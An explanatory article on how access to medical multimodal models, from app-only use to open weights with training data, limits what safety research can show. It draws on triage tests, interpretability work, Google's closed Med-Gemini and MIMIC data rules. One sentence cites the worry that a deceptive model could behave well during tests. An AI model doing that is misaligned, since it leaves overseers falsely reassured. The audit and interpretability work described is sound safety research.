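# Access to large medical multimodal models and its effect on safety research

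## What researchers can do at each level of access to a model

A medical multimodal model takes medical images and text and answers in words. Some also accept 3D scans, audio or a patient's records. A doctor can give one a chest X-ray and ask whether it shows pneumonia. Companies run most of the strongest models on their own servers. Outsiders reach these closed models through an app or an API, which lets a program send the model inputs and get its outputs back. With an open-weight model, outsiders can download the weights, which are the billions of numbers set in training, and run, inspect and alter the model themselves.

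Most clinical research has used closed models. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, and OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models those studies evaluated. Far fewer studies have tested models on images, even in ophthalmology, which depends on them. Of the 187 studies reviewed in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 19 gave a model images with text and 25 tested at least one open model.

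A researcher's access to a model limits the questions an experiment can answer. Anyone who can use the model through an app can count how often it misses an emergency, but finding out why it missed one may require access to its internal values, such as weights and activations.

### One X-ray, one question

A researcher might ask MedGemma 4B, a small medical model that Google has released for download, "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" Like most medical multimodal models, it has the three parts described in *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026): an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

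Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder, a network of about 400 million parameters, cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each of the 4,096 patches into a vector (a list of numbers). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for Gemma 3 4B, the general model on which Google built MedGemma 4B. The connector then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches to produce a 16 by 16 grid and multiplies each of the 256 resulting vectors by a matrix, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out. Each vector now has 2,560 numbers, the width the language model works with, and represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The language model then handles the 256 image vectors as tokens, alongside the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the question.

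The language model has 34 layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

$$x_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l-1)} + \sum_i A_i^{(l)}(t) + F^{(l)}\big(x_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $x_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. This is how information from the image reaches the words of the question. The last term is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks the next token.

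Activations are the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers. For the 256 image tokens alone, the residual stream holds about 22 million of them across the 34 layers, but the doctor sees only "Yes" or "No". *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, size or image encoder design, so an outsider could not even draw a diagram of the model.

In white-box tests, researchers read or change a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to see what information they contain. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations using only a few of its many thousands of features at a time, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes.

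Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, applied patching to a failure that fits the X-ray example. The image shows pneumonia, the accompanying text mentions that the patient has no cough, and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. They measured the model's leaning by the margin $\delta = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$, with and without the misleading text. Then they replaced the output of one layer in the misled run with the same layer's output from the clean run, and scored the layer by

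$$S_l = |\delta_m - \delta_c| - |\delta_p - \delta_c|$$

where $\delta_c$ is the margin in the clean run, $\delta_m$ the margin in the misled run and $\delta_p$ the margin after patching layer $l$. A high score means that restoring this one layer undoes much of the damage. In Hulu-Med 4B, an open medical model, the score peaked across layers 12 to 17. Fewer than 1% of the attention heads had a strong effect on the error while mattering little to clean cases. Across the models in the study, targeted interventions cut the rate at which answers followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. An outsider with only a closed model's text output can observe the wrong answer and nothing after it.

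### From black-box audits to six levels

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued before these medical experiments that outside auditors need more than a model's outputs. At the time, outside auditors of the leading systems mostly had black-box access, meaning that they could send inputs and read outputs. The paper pointed out that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and that queries cannot separate a model from the filters around it. An auditor with access to weights, activations and gradients can search directly for inputs that break the model, and can fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see whether suppressed abilities come back.

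Casper and colleagues used sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, as their example for interpretability. If no classifier could detect from a model's internals whether the user had revealed liberal or conservative views, that would be better evidence against political pandering than any number of sample answers. It would still not be proof, because the classifier might be too simple or have had too few examples. They also wanted auditors to have access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they called outside-the-box access.

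Practice has changed slowly since. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box APIs and dependent on the developer's discretion. The exceptions it lists are some government tests before release and pilots with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research.

People also use the colour terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts token probabilities and hidden activations as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and system prompts but no access to internals. For medical models, it is clearer to name what the researcher gets, which ranges from an app to weights with training data. Researchers have now used one set of emergency cases at three of these levels.

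In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary web page to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variants that changed the patient's race, gender and circumstances. The tool had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). It recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to two emergency scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and early diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). It made no such error in another 128 responses, on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

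With only an app, researchers can show that a product in public use fails in a particular way and that the failures are concentrated in emergencies that are still developing. Through the app, the team could not control the model version or the temperature, which sets how random the output is.

An API with text output gives researchers more control, because they can repeat a case many times and change a single instruction. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested leading models by API because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25 with the same change. Two Claude models each recommended emergency care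 in all 25 runs in both formats.

When the same team ran all 60 original cases through six models, the earlier result no longer looked like an artefact of the exam format. Free-text rewrites scored slightly worse than the original prompt this time, 78.7% against 81.8%. On the four emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 50% of free-text answers and 17% of lettered ones. All of those free-text errors advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges had to score as C. The answer format clearly affects the measured failure rate and can raise or lower it. Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone where in the model the difference arises.

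Some APIs also return token probabilities, which most methods for estimating a model's confidence in its answer start from. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model, for example, needs to know how much to trust it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) use this example in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* to show what text output leaves out. With text-only access, a researcher can ask the model for a percentage, but nothing guarantees that it is related to the probability the model assigned to its answer.

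In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence indicates which of its answers are right. They asked the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma to identify the tissue type in 17,184 image patches of colorectal tissue from two patient cohorts and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. It gave the same confidence for 96% of the patches in the first cohort. The AUROC, which measures how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.499 in one cohort and 0.528 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. The result depends on the model and the prompt. Gemma 3 reached 0.70 with the same prompt, and MedGemma gave more useful confidence numbers with a restructured prompt.

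The interface also returned the 20 most probable tokens at the position of the label, with their probabilities. In the first cohort, these probabilities seemed to do better than the stated number. But all nine tissue types appeared among the 20 tokens for only 937 of 2,001 patches, and on those patches the stated number did better. With long medical terms, averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model gave the first token a very low probability and the rest very high ones once the first was in place, so the average was still fairly high, at 0.754.

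An API can also return embeddings, the vectors that an encoder produces for an image. A researcher can use them to train a classifier or measure the distance between two sets of images, without access to the encoder's layers.

Gated weights come next. Researchers can download them after accepting terms, as with MedGemma, or proving credentials. They can then run parts of the model separately. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which concerns artificially generated chest X-rays, ran only the image encoder of MedGemma 1.5 and averaged its 4,096 patch vectors, taken from before the connector. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, as *MedGemma vs GPT-4* did by training MedGemma 4B further on labelled disease images. The gate restricts who may have the weights and what they may pass on to others, but researchers with access can run nearly any experiment that open weights allow.

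With open weights, anyone can repeat the analysis on the identical model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran the triage cases through two sizes of Gemma 3 and through Qwen3-8B to test whether requiring a letter answer changes how a model represents the patient, or only how it turns that representation into an answer. Probes on the activations over the patient's story distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whether or not the model had to answer with a letter (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00). At the token just before the letter, the medical features the team had identified were inactive. In the Gemma models, features tied to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured influence on the letter.

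So these models had the information about urgency, and the format seems to interfere late, when they select an answer. The evidence is limited to 60 cases and three medical features per layer, and the sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations with errors of roughly 14% for Gemma and 34% for Qwen. The models are also far smaller than GPT-5.2. Free text helped the 4-billion-parameter Gemma but hurt the 12-billion one, so these results are a poor basis for guessing what happens inside a closed model of unknown size.

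At the last level, researchers get the training data and code along with the weights. They can then check whether test cases were in the training set, or retrain the model with one source of data left out. In the colorectal study, Sinhal and colleagues trained a small image classifier for comparison, and it scored 99.7% on the first cohort. Because they had the training data and knew how its curators had divided it, they could see that patches from the same tissue slides were on both sides of the split, so they drew no conclusions from the score. They also tested PLIP, a pathology model with public weights. It is unknown whether PLIP's training images overlap with the test images, and studying the weights alone is unlikely to settle this.

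### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues find three obstacles to drawing valid scientific inferences from experiments on closed language models.

A provider can change a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at telling whether a number is prime differed by as much as 60% between versions of the same model, and both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. Medical researchers have paid little attention to versioning. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 articles and found only one that fully described the version it tested.

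The second problem is credit assignment. A closed product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components, and an outsider cannot tell which of them produced a given behaviour. In the ChatGPT Health data, the app responded to a patient with suicidal thoughts and an identified method by showing its crisis message in all 16 runs when the case had no laboratory values or vital signs, but in none of 16 when it included them. Either the language model or a separate filter may be responsible for the difference, and each would need a different fix.

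The third restriction is on information, where the interface returns text but not the model's probabilities or internal states. This restriction affects the diagnosis example and any other test that needs the probability a model assigned to an answer it did not give.

Michaelov and colleagues then set research goals against access.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
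|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a thing (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Generating candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if someone mitigates versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if someone mitigates versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if someone mitigates all three problems | Yes |
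| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

By this table, the ChatGPT Health result shows that the reported behavior can occur, but it is much weaker evidence of how the product performs today.

The "Yes" entries for open weights assume that researchers run the weights themselves or know exactly what their host is running. Otherwise, an open model can have the versioning problem too. Sinhal and colleagues used MedGemma, whose weights are public, through a university gateway that displayed no version number. When they repeated a run on 1,800 patches, 54 labels (3%) changed, while none changed on 1,800 patches from the other cohort. They could not say why.

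### When outputs are enough

Many safety questions are only about behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues themselves accept that anyone studying the harm a deployed product does to its users should study that product, closed or not. Drug regulators likewise base approval on trial results, sometimes without knowing how the drug works.

Explanations can also do harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasoning text a model writes before its answer may not reflect the computation behind it, yet encourages people to defer to it. We can learn how far to trust a prediction without an explanation, as we do by comparing a washing machine's predicted finishing time with when it actually finishes. The paper's argument is about explanations in words, so it has less force against patching, where an experimenter changes an activation and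 measures what happens.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that a less accurate but explainable medical system may sometimes do patients more good, because clinicians may not adopt a system they cannot interpret. This is a response to the view that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one is ethically indefensible in medicine. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes a common worry among safety researchers that a model capable of deception could behave well during tests, in which case its outputs alone would be falsely reassuring.

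The behavioural position seems largely right for a hospital deciding whether to use a model. The hospital needs to know how often the model errs on patients like its own, and a good trial measures that. Of the 4,609 studies that Chen and colleagues found, 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. A lack of access to weights isn't what limits such trials, since running one doesn't require weights or activations.

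A trial provides weaker evidence about presentations too rare to appear in its sample, and knowing the mechanism could help with those. A trial also needs a model that stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed provider that lets users fix an exact version, keeps old versions available and gives assurances that it will do both. A hospital that tested a closed model in March has evidence about that version, but may be unable to find out whether it is still using the same version in June.

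## Med-PaLM M and Med-Gemini, published without their weights

Most researchers have never been able to run the triage cases on Med-PaLM M (2023) or Med-Gemini (2024), as anyone with an API account could on GPT-5.2. Both are families of Google models that set records on medical tests when they came out. Google published long papers about them but did not release the weights. A few partners have used Med-Gemini, and everyone else has had to work from the papers and the public datasets behind some of the tests.

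### What the models could do

Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, wanted one model that could handle many kinds of medical data. To build Med-PaLM M, they fine-tuned all the parameters of PaLM-E, a model Google first developed for robots, on 14 tasks from 12 open datasets. The tasks covered exam questions, skin lesions, mammograms, chest X-ray reports and genetic variants, among others. They found earlier results to compare with for 12 of the tasks, and Med-PaLM M beat those results on five.

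They trained the model in three sizes. The total counts both the language model and the image encoder.

| | 12B | 84B | 562B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8B | 62B | 540B |
| Image encoder | 4B | 22B | 22B |
| Accuracy on MedQA (US licensing exam questions) | 29.22% | 46.11% | 69.68% |
| AUROC on mammograms (VinDr-Mammo) | 66.29% | 71.76% | 71.42% |
| Clinical errors per chest X-ray report | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
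| Cases where raters preferred its report to the radiologist's | 34.05% | 40.50% | 32.00% |

Exam accuracy more than doubled with model size, but performance on images mostly stopped improving at 84B parameters. Tu and colleagues suspected the image encoder, since the two larger models shared the same one. If the encoder loses a faint lesion, a bigger language model can't recover it. Other possible causes they listed were that they had shrunk every image to 224 by 224 pixels and had trained the largest model for fewer steps, which may have hurt its X-ray reports. Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time, and only Google could do that with these models.

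The last row comes from a blinded comparison in which four radiologists in India ranked reports on 246 chest X-rays. The 40.5% figure appears in the paper's abstract. The radiologists ranked the original radiologist's report first in 37% of cases, the 84B model's in 26%, and a report from one of the other two model sizes in the rest.

Med-Gemini followed in spring 2024. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu et al., 2024) reported 91.1% on MedQA, against 86.5% for Google's earlier text model, Med-PaLM 2. The model wrote several lines of reasoning for each question. When it was uncertain of the answer, it wrote web search queries and tried again with the results. An exact rerun would therefore need the model, the search procedure and the web as it was in 2024.

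*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes further versions of Med-Gemini trained for 2D images, 3D scans and genetic risk scores. Radiologists compared the model's chest X-ray reports with the originals. On X-rays from a hospital group in India, they rated the model's report at least as good in 96% of normal cases and 65% of abnormal ones. On MIMIC-CXR, a public American dataset, the figures were 57% and 43%. The 3D version wrote reports on 92 CT scans of the head and neck. One radiologist judged that 53% of these reports would have led to the right care and 17% were at least as good as the original.

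These scores are now out of date, but they are still a good test case for how much an outsider can verify when a developer publishes a model's results without releasing its weights.

### What an outsider can check

Tu and colleagues used only open datasets, and Saab and colleagues used open datasets for all but three tasks. Yang, Xu and colleagues used five private datasets as well as open ones. Google promised to publish several corrections to the public data, including its clinicians' review of MedQA, revised labels for MIMIC-CXR and new training and test splits for two datasets.

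| Claim | Test data | What an outsider can check without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% of MedQA questions are unfit for testing | Public, with a promised re-annotation | The whole claim |
| Med-PaLM M's skin lesion data had the same patients in training and test sets | Public | The overlap, given the original split, but not its effect on the score |
| Med-PaLM M's scores on 14 tasks | Public | The questions and answers, and how other models do on them |
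| Med-Gemini's 91.1% on MedQA | Public | The same |
| Raters preferred Med-PaLM M's report in 40.5% of cases | Public, with permission | The X-rays and the radiologists' reports |
| Med-Gemini beats the general Gemini Ultra on MIMIC-CXR labels | Public, with promised revised labels | Whether the revised labels are right |
| 96% of Med-Gemini's reports on normal Indian X-rays match or beat the originals | Private | Nothing |
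| 53% of its CT reports would lead to the right care | Private | Nothing beyond the printed examples |

Outsiders can fully check only the claims about the data. These checks matter because a model that scores 91.1% on MedQA misses 8.9% of the questions, and Google's clinicians found almost as large a share unfit. For the skin lesion dataset, Yang, Xu and colleagues disclosed that patients overlapped between the training and test sets used for Med-PaLM M. Saab and colleagues retrained a Med-Gemini model on a new split of the same dataset, and its score fell by 7.1%. Anyone with the original split could have found the overlap, but only a team that could retrain the model could measure the drop.

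Outsiders can also compare Google's own statements. The blog post that announced the models, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), lists glaucoma among eight outcomes that the genetic version predicted better than older linear scores. The paper reports an improvement on all of them except glaucoma.

The best-known outside finding about Med-Gemini also came from a reader. One of the CT reports that Google published mentions an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". There is no such body part. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), a neurologist, Bryan Moore, spotted the phrase and told Google. The company changed it to "basal" in the blog post without saying so, then restored the original output with a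 caption after Moore complained publicly. In the caption, Corrado and Barral call "basilar" a common transcription error that the model learned from its training data, and add that the meaning is unchanged.

That explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. The obvious check is to count how often the phrase occurs in the training reports, but those are private. A researcher with API access could ask the model where the basilar ganglia are and what a stroke there would do to a patient, and one with the weights could compare the activations for "basilar ganglia" with those for the basal ganglia and the basilar artery. Google also says that the model found a real abnormality that the radiologist missed, but outsiders cannot check this either, because the scan comes from a private dataset.

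Testing the general model underneath can't replace testing the medical version. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024) tested Google's Gemini on medical questions and images, measured how often it made things up, and compared it with open and commercial models. But fine-tuning can change such results a great deal. When Yang, Xu and colleagues asked whether photographs of the retina showed hard exudates (fatty deposits that are a sign of diabetic eye disease), Gemini Ultra was right 55.2% of the time, on a test where guessing gives 50%, and the medical version was right 88.4% of the time.

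### What became of the promised access

Both Med-Gemini papers promised work with partners and named Google Cloud's APIs as the means of accessing the models. Google already had a medical service there. In April 2023, *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare* (Gupta and Waldron, 2023) announced limited access to Med-PaLM 2. Healthcare Dive reported that the first testers included the hospital company HCA, the Mayo Clinic and the records vendor Meditech. That December, Google launched MedLM, a service built on Med-PaLM 2, for approved customers in the United States, according to HIT Consultant (2023). Tech Observer reported that Google planned to add models based on Gemini.

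MedLM was of limited use for safety research. Google Cloud's *MedLM API* page describes a service that drafts answers to medical questions "given as text", so researchers could not use it to test how a model reads X-rays. Google Cloud's *MedLM model card* forbids use for diagnosis, treatment and direct patient care but allows non-clinical research, so an approved customer could have run black-box tests on written cases.

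Google then retired the service. A reply in *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, gives 29 September 2025 as the date access would end. Anyone who published a test of MedLM before then can no longer repeat the test.

For Med-Gemini, Corrado and Barral offered a form for organizations that wanted to work with Google's researchers, and said that the model was not a commercial product. The Verge reported that by August 2025 Med-Gemini's trusted tester programme had stopped taking new entrants. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, told The Verge that she had seen newer versions hallucinate in research settings. The article gives no error rate, so other researchers cannot tell from it how large the problem was.

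Google has made AMIE, its conversational diagnostic system, available only through studies. AMIE interviews a patient and suggests diagnoses and next steps. After tests with actors playing patients, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tried it with real patients, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026). ReachMD's *Conversational AI (AMIE) in Urgent Care* (2026) reports that the study involved 100 adults with urgent care appointments. A safety supervisor could interrupt the conversation.

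In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with the healthcare provider Included Health, pending ethics approval. The trial would recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare AI-supported care with standard practice. That August, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) still called AMIE a research system and reported tests of a video version in simulated consultations.

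Trials like these measure how patients fare and give outside clinicians a real role. But Google chooses the partners and agrees on the design with them, so a researcher who suspects a particular failure can't simply test for it.

### Does the safety reason hold up?

In the Med-PaLM M paper, Tu and colleagues wrote only that they would not be able to open-source the language models, and that they had described their methods so that others could try them elsewhere. They gave no safety reason for withholding the weights. In the Med-Gemini papers, Yang, Xu and colleagues cited "safety concerns associated with unmonitored use in medical settings", and Saab and colleagues gave nearly the same reason.

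There is a serious case for withholding the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see how they use it, fix a dangerous error in every copy, or recall it. Someone could train the model to drop its warnings and sell it to patients as a doctor. A developer keeps some control over a hosted service, as Google did when it set terms for MedLM and later shut it down.

Liability is another reason for Google to withhold the weights. Google Cloud barred customers from using MedLM to give medical advice or for any purpose that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. A licence for downloadable weights could include the same restrictions, but Google would have little chance of noticing a breach and might still have to defend itself in court if a patient were harmed.

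Google also had commercial reasons, though neither Med-Gemini paper mentions them. Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model, so anyone who received Med-Gemini's weights would also have received most of what Google had put into Gemini, which it sells. The same is true of Med-PaLM M and PaLM. This very likely played a part in the decision. Some of Med-Gemini's training data came from private hospital datasets, which may have been another obstacle because models can memorise patient records.

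Withholding the weights prevents unmonitored copies of Med-PaLM M and Med-Gemini, but it does much less to prevent unmonitored medical use of AI in general. Patients can already ask ChatGPT Health about their symptoms, despite its triage errors. Google released the smaller MedGemma for download in 2025, so it evidently accepted some unmonitored use of a weaker model.

Monitoring also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a mistake. The paper with the "basilar ganglia" report was published with the error even though it had more than 50 authors and medical professionals had reviewed it. Several doctors who spoke to The Verge worried that clinicians will stop checking a system that is usually right. If they are right, a hospital that uses a closed model under contract has the same problem as one that runs its own copy.

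Med-Gemini is harder to check independently than MedGemma. Within about two months of MedGemma's release, Gichoya had shown it an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. When she gave the patient's age and sex, the model found the problem. When she asked only what the X-ray showed, it described a normal chest. Two examples like this don't establish an error rate, but other researchers can repeat the test on a thousand X-rays. Only Google and people it gives access to can do that with Med-Gemini.

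Google does want some outside testing. In the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026), Google's chief health officer, Michael Howell, describes the aim of building a "safe testing harness" with health systems. This fits the stated reason well, since a hospital that wants to use a model on patients should have someone monitoring it.

The concern about unmonitored use in clinics applies much less to research on stored images, because a university team that runs old, anonymised scans through a model isn't treating patients. Google could object that the team might leak the weights, and with them Gemini, or extract patient data from them. Those are reasonable objections to giving the team a copy, but weaker objections to letting it send scans to a model on Google's servers.

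## Patient records that cannot be sent to an outside model

Even if Google let outside researchers send scans to Med-Gemini, many would not be allowed to send the scans they have. Hospitals often share patient records on conditions that rule out passing them to an outside company. A widely used example is MIMIC, a collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get it from PhysioNet, a medical data archive managed by an MIT laboratory, with more than 250,000 registered users.

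*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the written part of the collection, which has 331,794 discharge summaries (letters that sum up a hospital stay) from 145,915 patients. The chest X-ray part, MIMIC-CXR, has 377,110 images, according to the MIMIC website. To remove names and other identifying details from the notes, Johnson and colleagues ran rules and a neural network over the text and replaced whatever either one flagged with three underscores. The method had caught 99.9% of such details in radiology reports, and a manual review of discharge summaries found none left.

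A letter with the patient's name removed still describes their illness in detail, and someone who knows the patient might recognise them. The hospital's ethics board also waived informed consent, so the researchers did not have to ask patients whether an AI company could read their letters.

### What the agreement forbids

To use MIMIC, a researcher must complete a training course on research with human subjects, get PhysioNet's approval and sign a data use agreement. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of "significant delays" in approval because of staffing changes.

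PhysioNet's agreement has ten clauses. Signers promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research, to keep it secure, not to try to identify any patient or institution, and not to share access with anyone else. If they publish results, they must put their code in an open repository.

Sending a letter to a company through its API counts as sharing it with someone else. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs or using it on online platforms. The same page also says that researchers who use a cloud service or an API should verify that the service doesn't retain the data, train on it or let humans review it. It strongly recommends running models locally instead. The page doesn't explain how these conditions fit with the ban, and several research teams have treated services that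 meet them as an exception.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (April 2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini on Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude. On the 2025 page, PhysioNet no longer endorses any platform and tells researchers to avoid any service whose practices they can't fully verify. A university team can't inspect a company's servers, so in practice it has to rely on the company's contract and documentation.

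OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default to catch misuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs. Even then, OpenAI's services for batches, file uploads and fine-tuning may store data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also cache encrypted values computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours to save computation. PhysioNet warns that caching can make a "zero retention" service insufficient, but doesn't say how much caching is too much.

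Whether a team can avoid data retention at Anthropic depends on the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that its Fable and Mythos models, including the current Fable 5.2, require 30 days of retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception. Using them through Amazon's or Google's cloud doesn't avoid retention, because the cloud provider then holds the data. AWS's *Data retention* says that nothing changed for Claude models older than Fable 5. A team with MIMIC letters can therefore test older Claude models under zero retention but can't, by default, test the strongest ones that way.

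*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system to detect patterns of misuse without retaining business customers' data. If such systems work and PhysioNet accepts them, companies would have less reason to exclude hospital records from their best models.

A service can comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and still fail to meet PhysioNet's retention requirement. HIPAA requires hospitals to sign business associate agreements with companies that process patient data for them. Anthropic says its HIPAA arrangement relies on safeguards such as encryption and access controls rather than immediate deletion.

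### Comparing two models on discharge letters

Suppose a team has 1,000 MIMIC discharge letters and wants to know whether a closed or an open model more often leaves out a serious diagnosis when rewriting a letter for the patient.

An open model is simple to use with these records because the team downloads it to its own server and no letter leaves the building. The team can also repeat runs, fine-tune the model or record its activations, as Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) did with 50 MIMIC letters in *What the model knows but does not say*. The team can instead use a rented server that it controls. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used one for some of its work and cited PhysioNet's guidance.

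To use the closed model, the team first needs a contract that meets PhysioNet's three conditions. It then has to check every other service that receives the letters. For example, many studies use a second language model to grade the first one's answers, and a grader that compares a summary with the original letter is given the letter too.

*EarlyDx* (2026), a test of how well models name diagnoses from emergency visits, used open models on local machines for all work that covered the full set of records, including the grading. It sent only the 6,975 test cases to closed models, using GPT-5.5 through Azure with human review disabled and Claude Opus 4.8 under a zero-retention agreement. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how models explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, also used zero retention for its calls to OpenAI.

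Other teams have relied on different safeguards. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) sent text derived from MIMIC to HIPAA-compliant services on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) used a university Azure account with a business associate agreement and an exemption from human review. PhysioNet does not certify any of these arrangements, so each team bears the risk of misreading the rule.

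| Step | Open model on the team's server | Closed model through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the letters | Yes | Only with no retention, no training on the data and no human review |
| Run all 1,000 letters through a discounted batch service | Not needed | No with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose batch services store data |
| Fine-tune on the letters | Yes | No with OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service stores data |
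| Record activations | Yes | No |

Some teams avoid the contracts by testing only open models. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on one server with four GPUs. Its completed runs took about 155 GPU-hours, which many university groups could manage. But its results can't show whether a leading closed model makes the same errors. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) also ran only open models on MIMIC.

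The team may publish its error rates for both models but must then share its code, and it may not post the letters. Adding notes that mark the serious diagnosis in each letter would create a derived dataset. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) says to treat derived datasets as sensitive and share them only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement. The models' rewritten letters probably fall under the same rule, since they repeat the patient's history. The agreement has no clause on quoting a sentence or two in a paper, and the *Role-Specialized* paper contains no excerpts, so the question did not arise there.

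Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison needs PhysioNet's approval. The open half also requires the model weights, while the closed half requires a suitable contract and a provider that still offers the same model.

The guidelines cover models as well as datasets. If the team fine-tunes its open model on the letters, the new weights count as sensitive too, because a model can memorise its training data.

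### Can a model give patients away?

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model trained on hospital records reveals about the patients in them. The model, EHRMamba2, was trained on MIMIC-IV. It takes a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, and predicts the codes that come next. Because the training data are available to researchers, the team could compare the model's output with the real records.

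They first gave the model part of a patient's record and let it continue. To measure how close the continuation $s_1$ came to the real record $s_2$, they used the distance

$$d_{EMD} = \inf_{T} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} T_{ij}\, d\big(h(s_{1,i}), h(s_{2,j})\big)$$

Here $h$ turns each code into a vector that reflects its medical meaning, and $d$ is the cosine distance between two vectors. $T$ pairs up codes from the two records, with a penalty for each hour between them. The distance between the records is small when the model predicts similar events at similar times.

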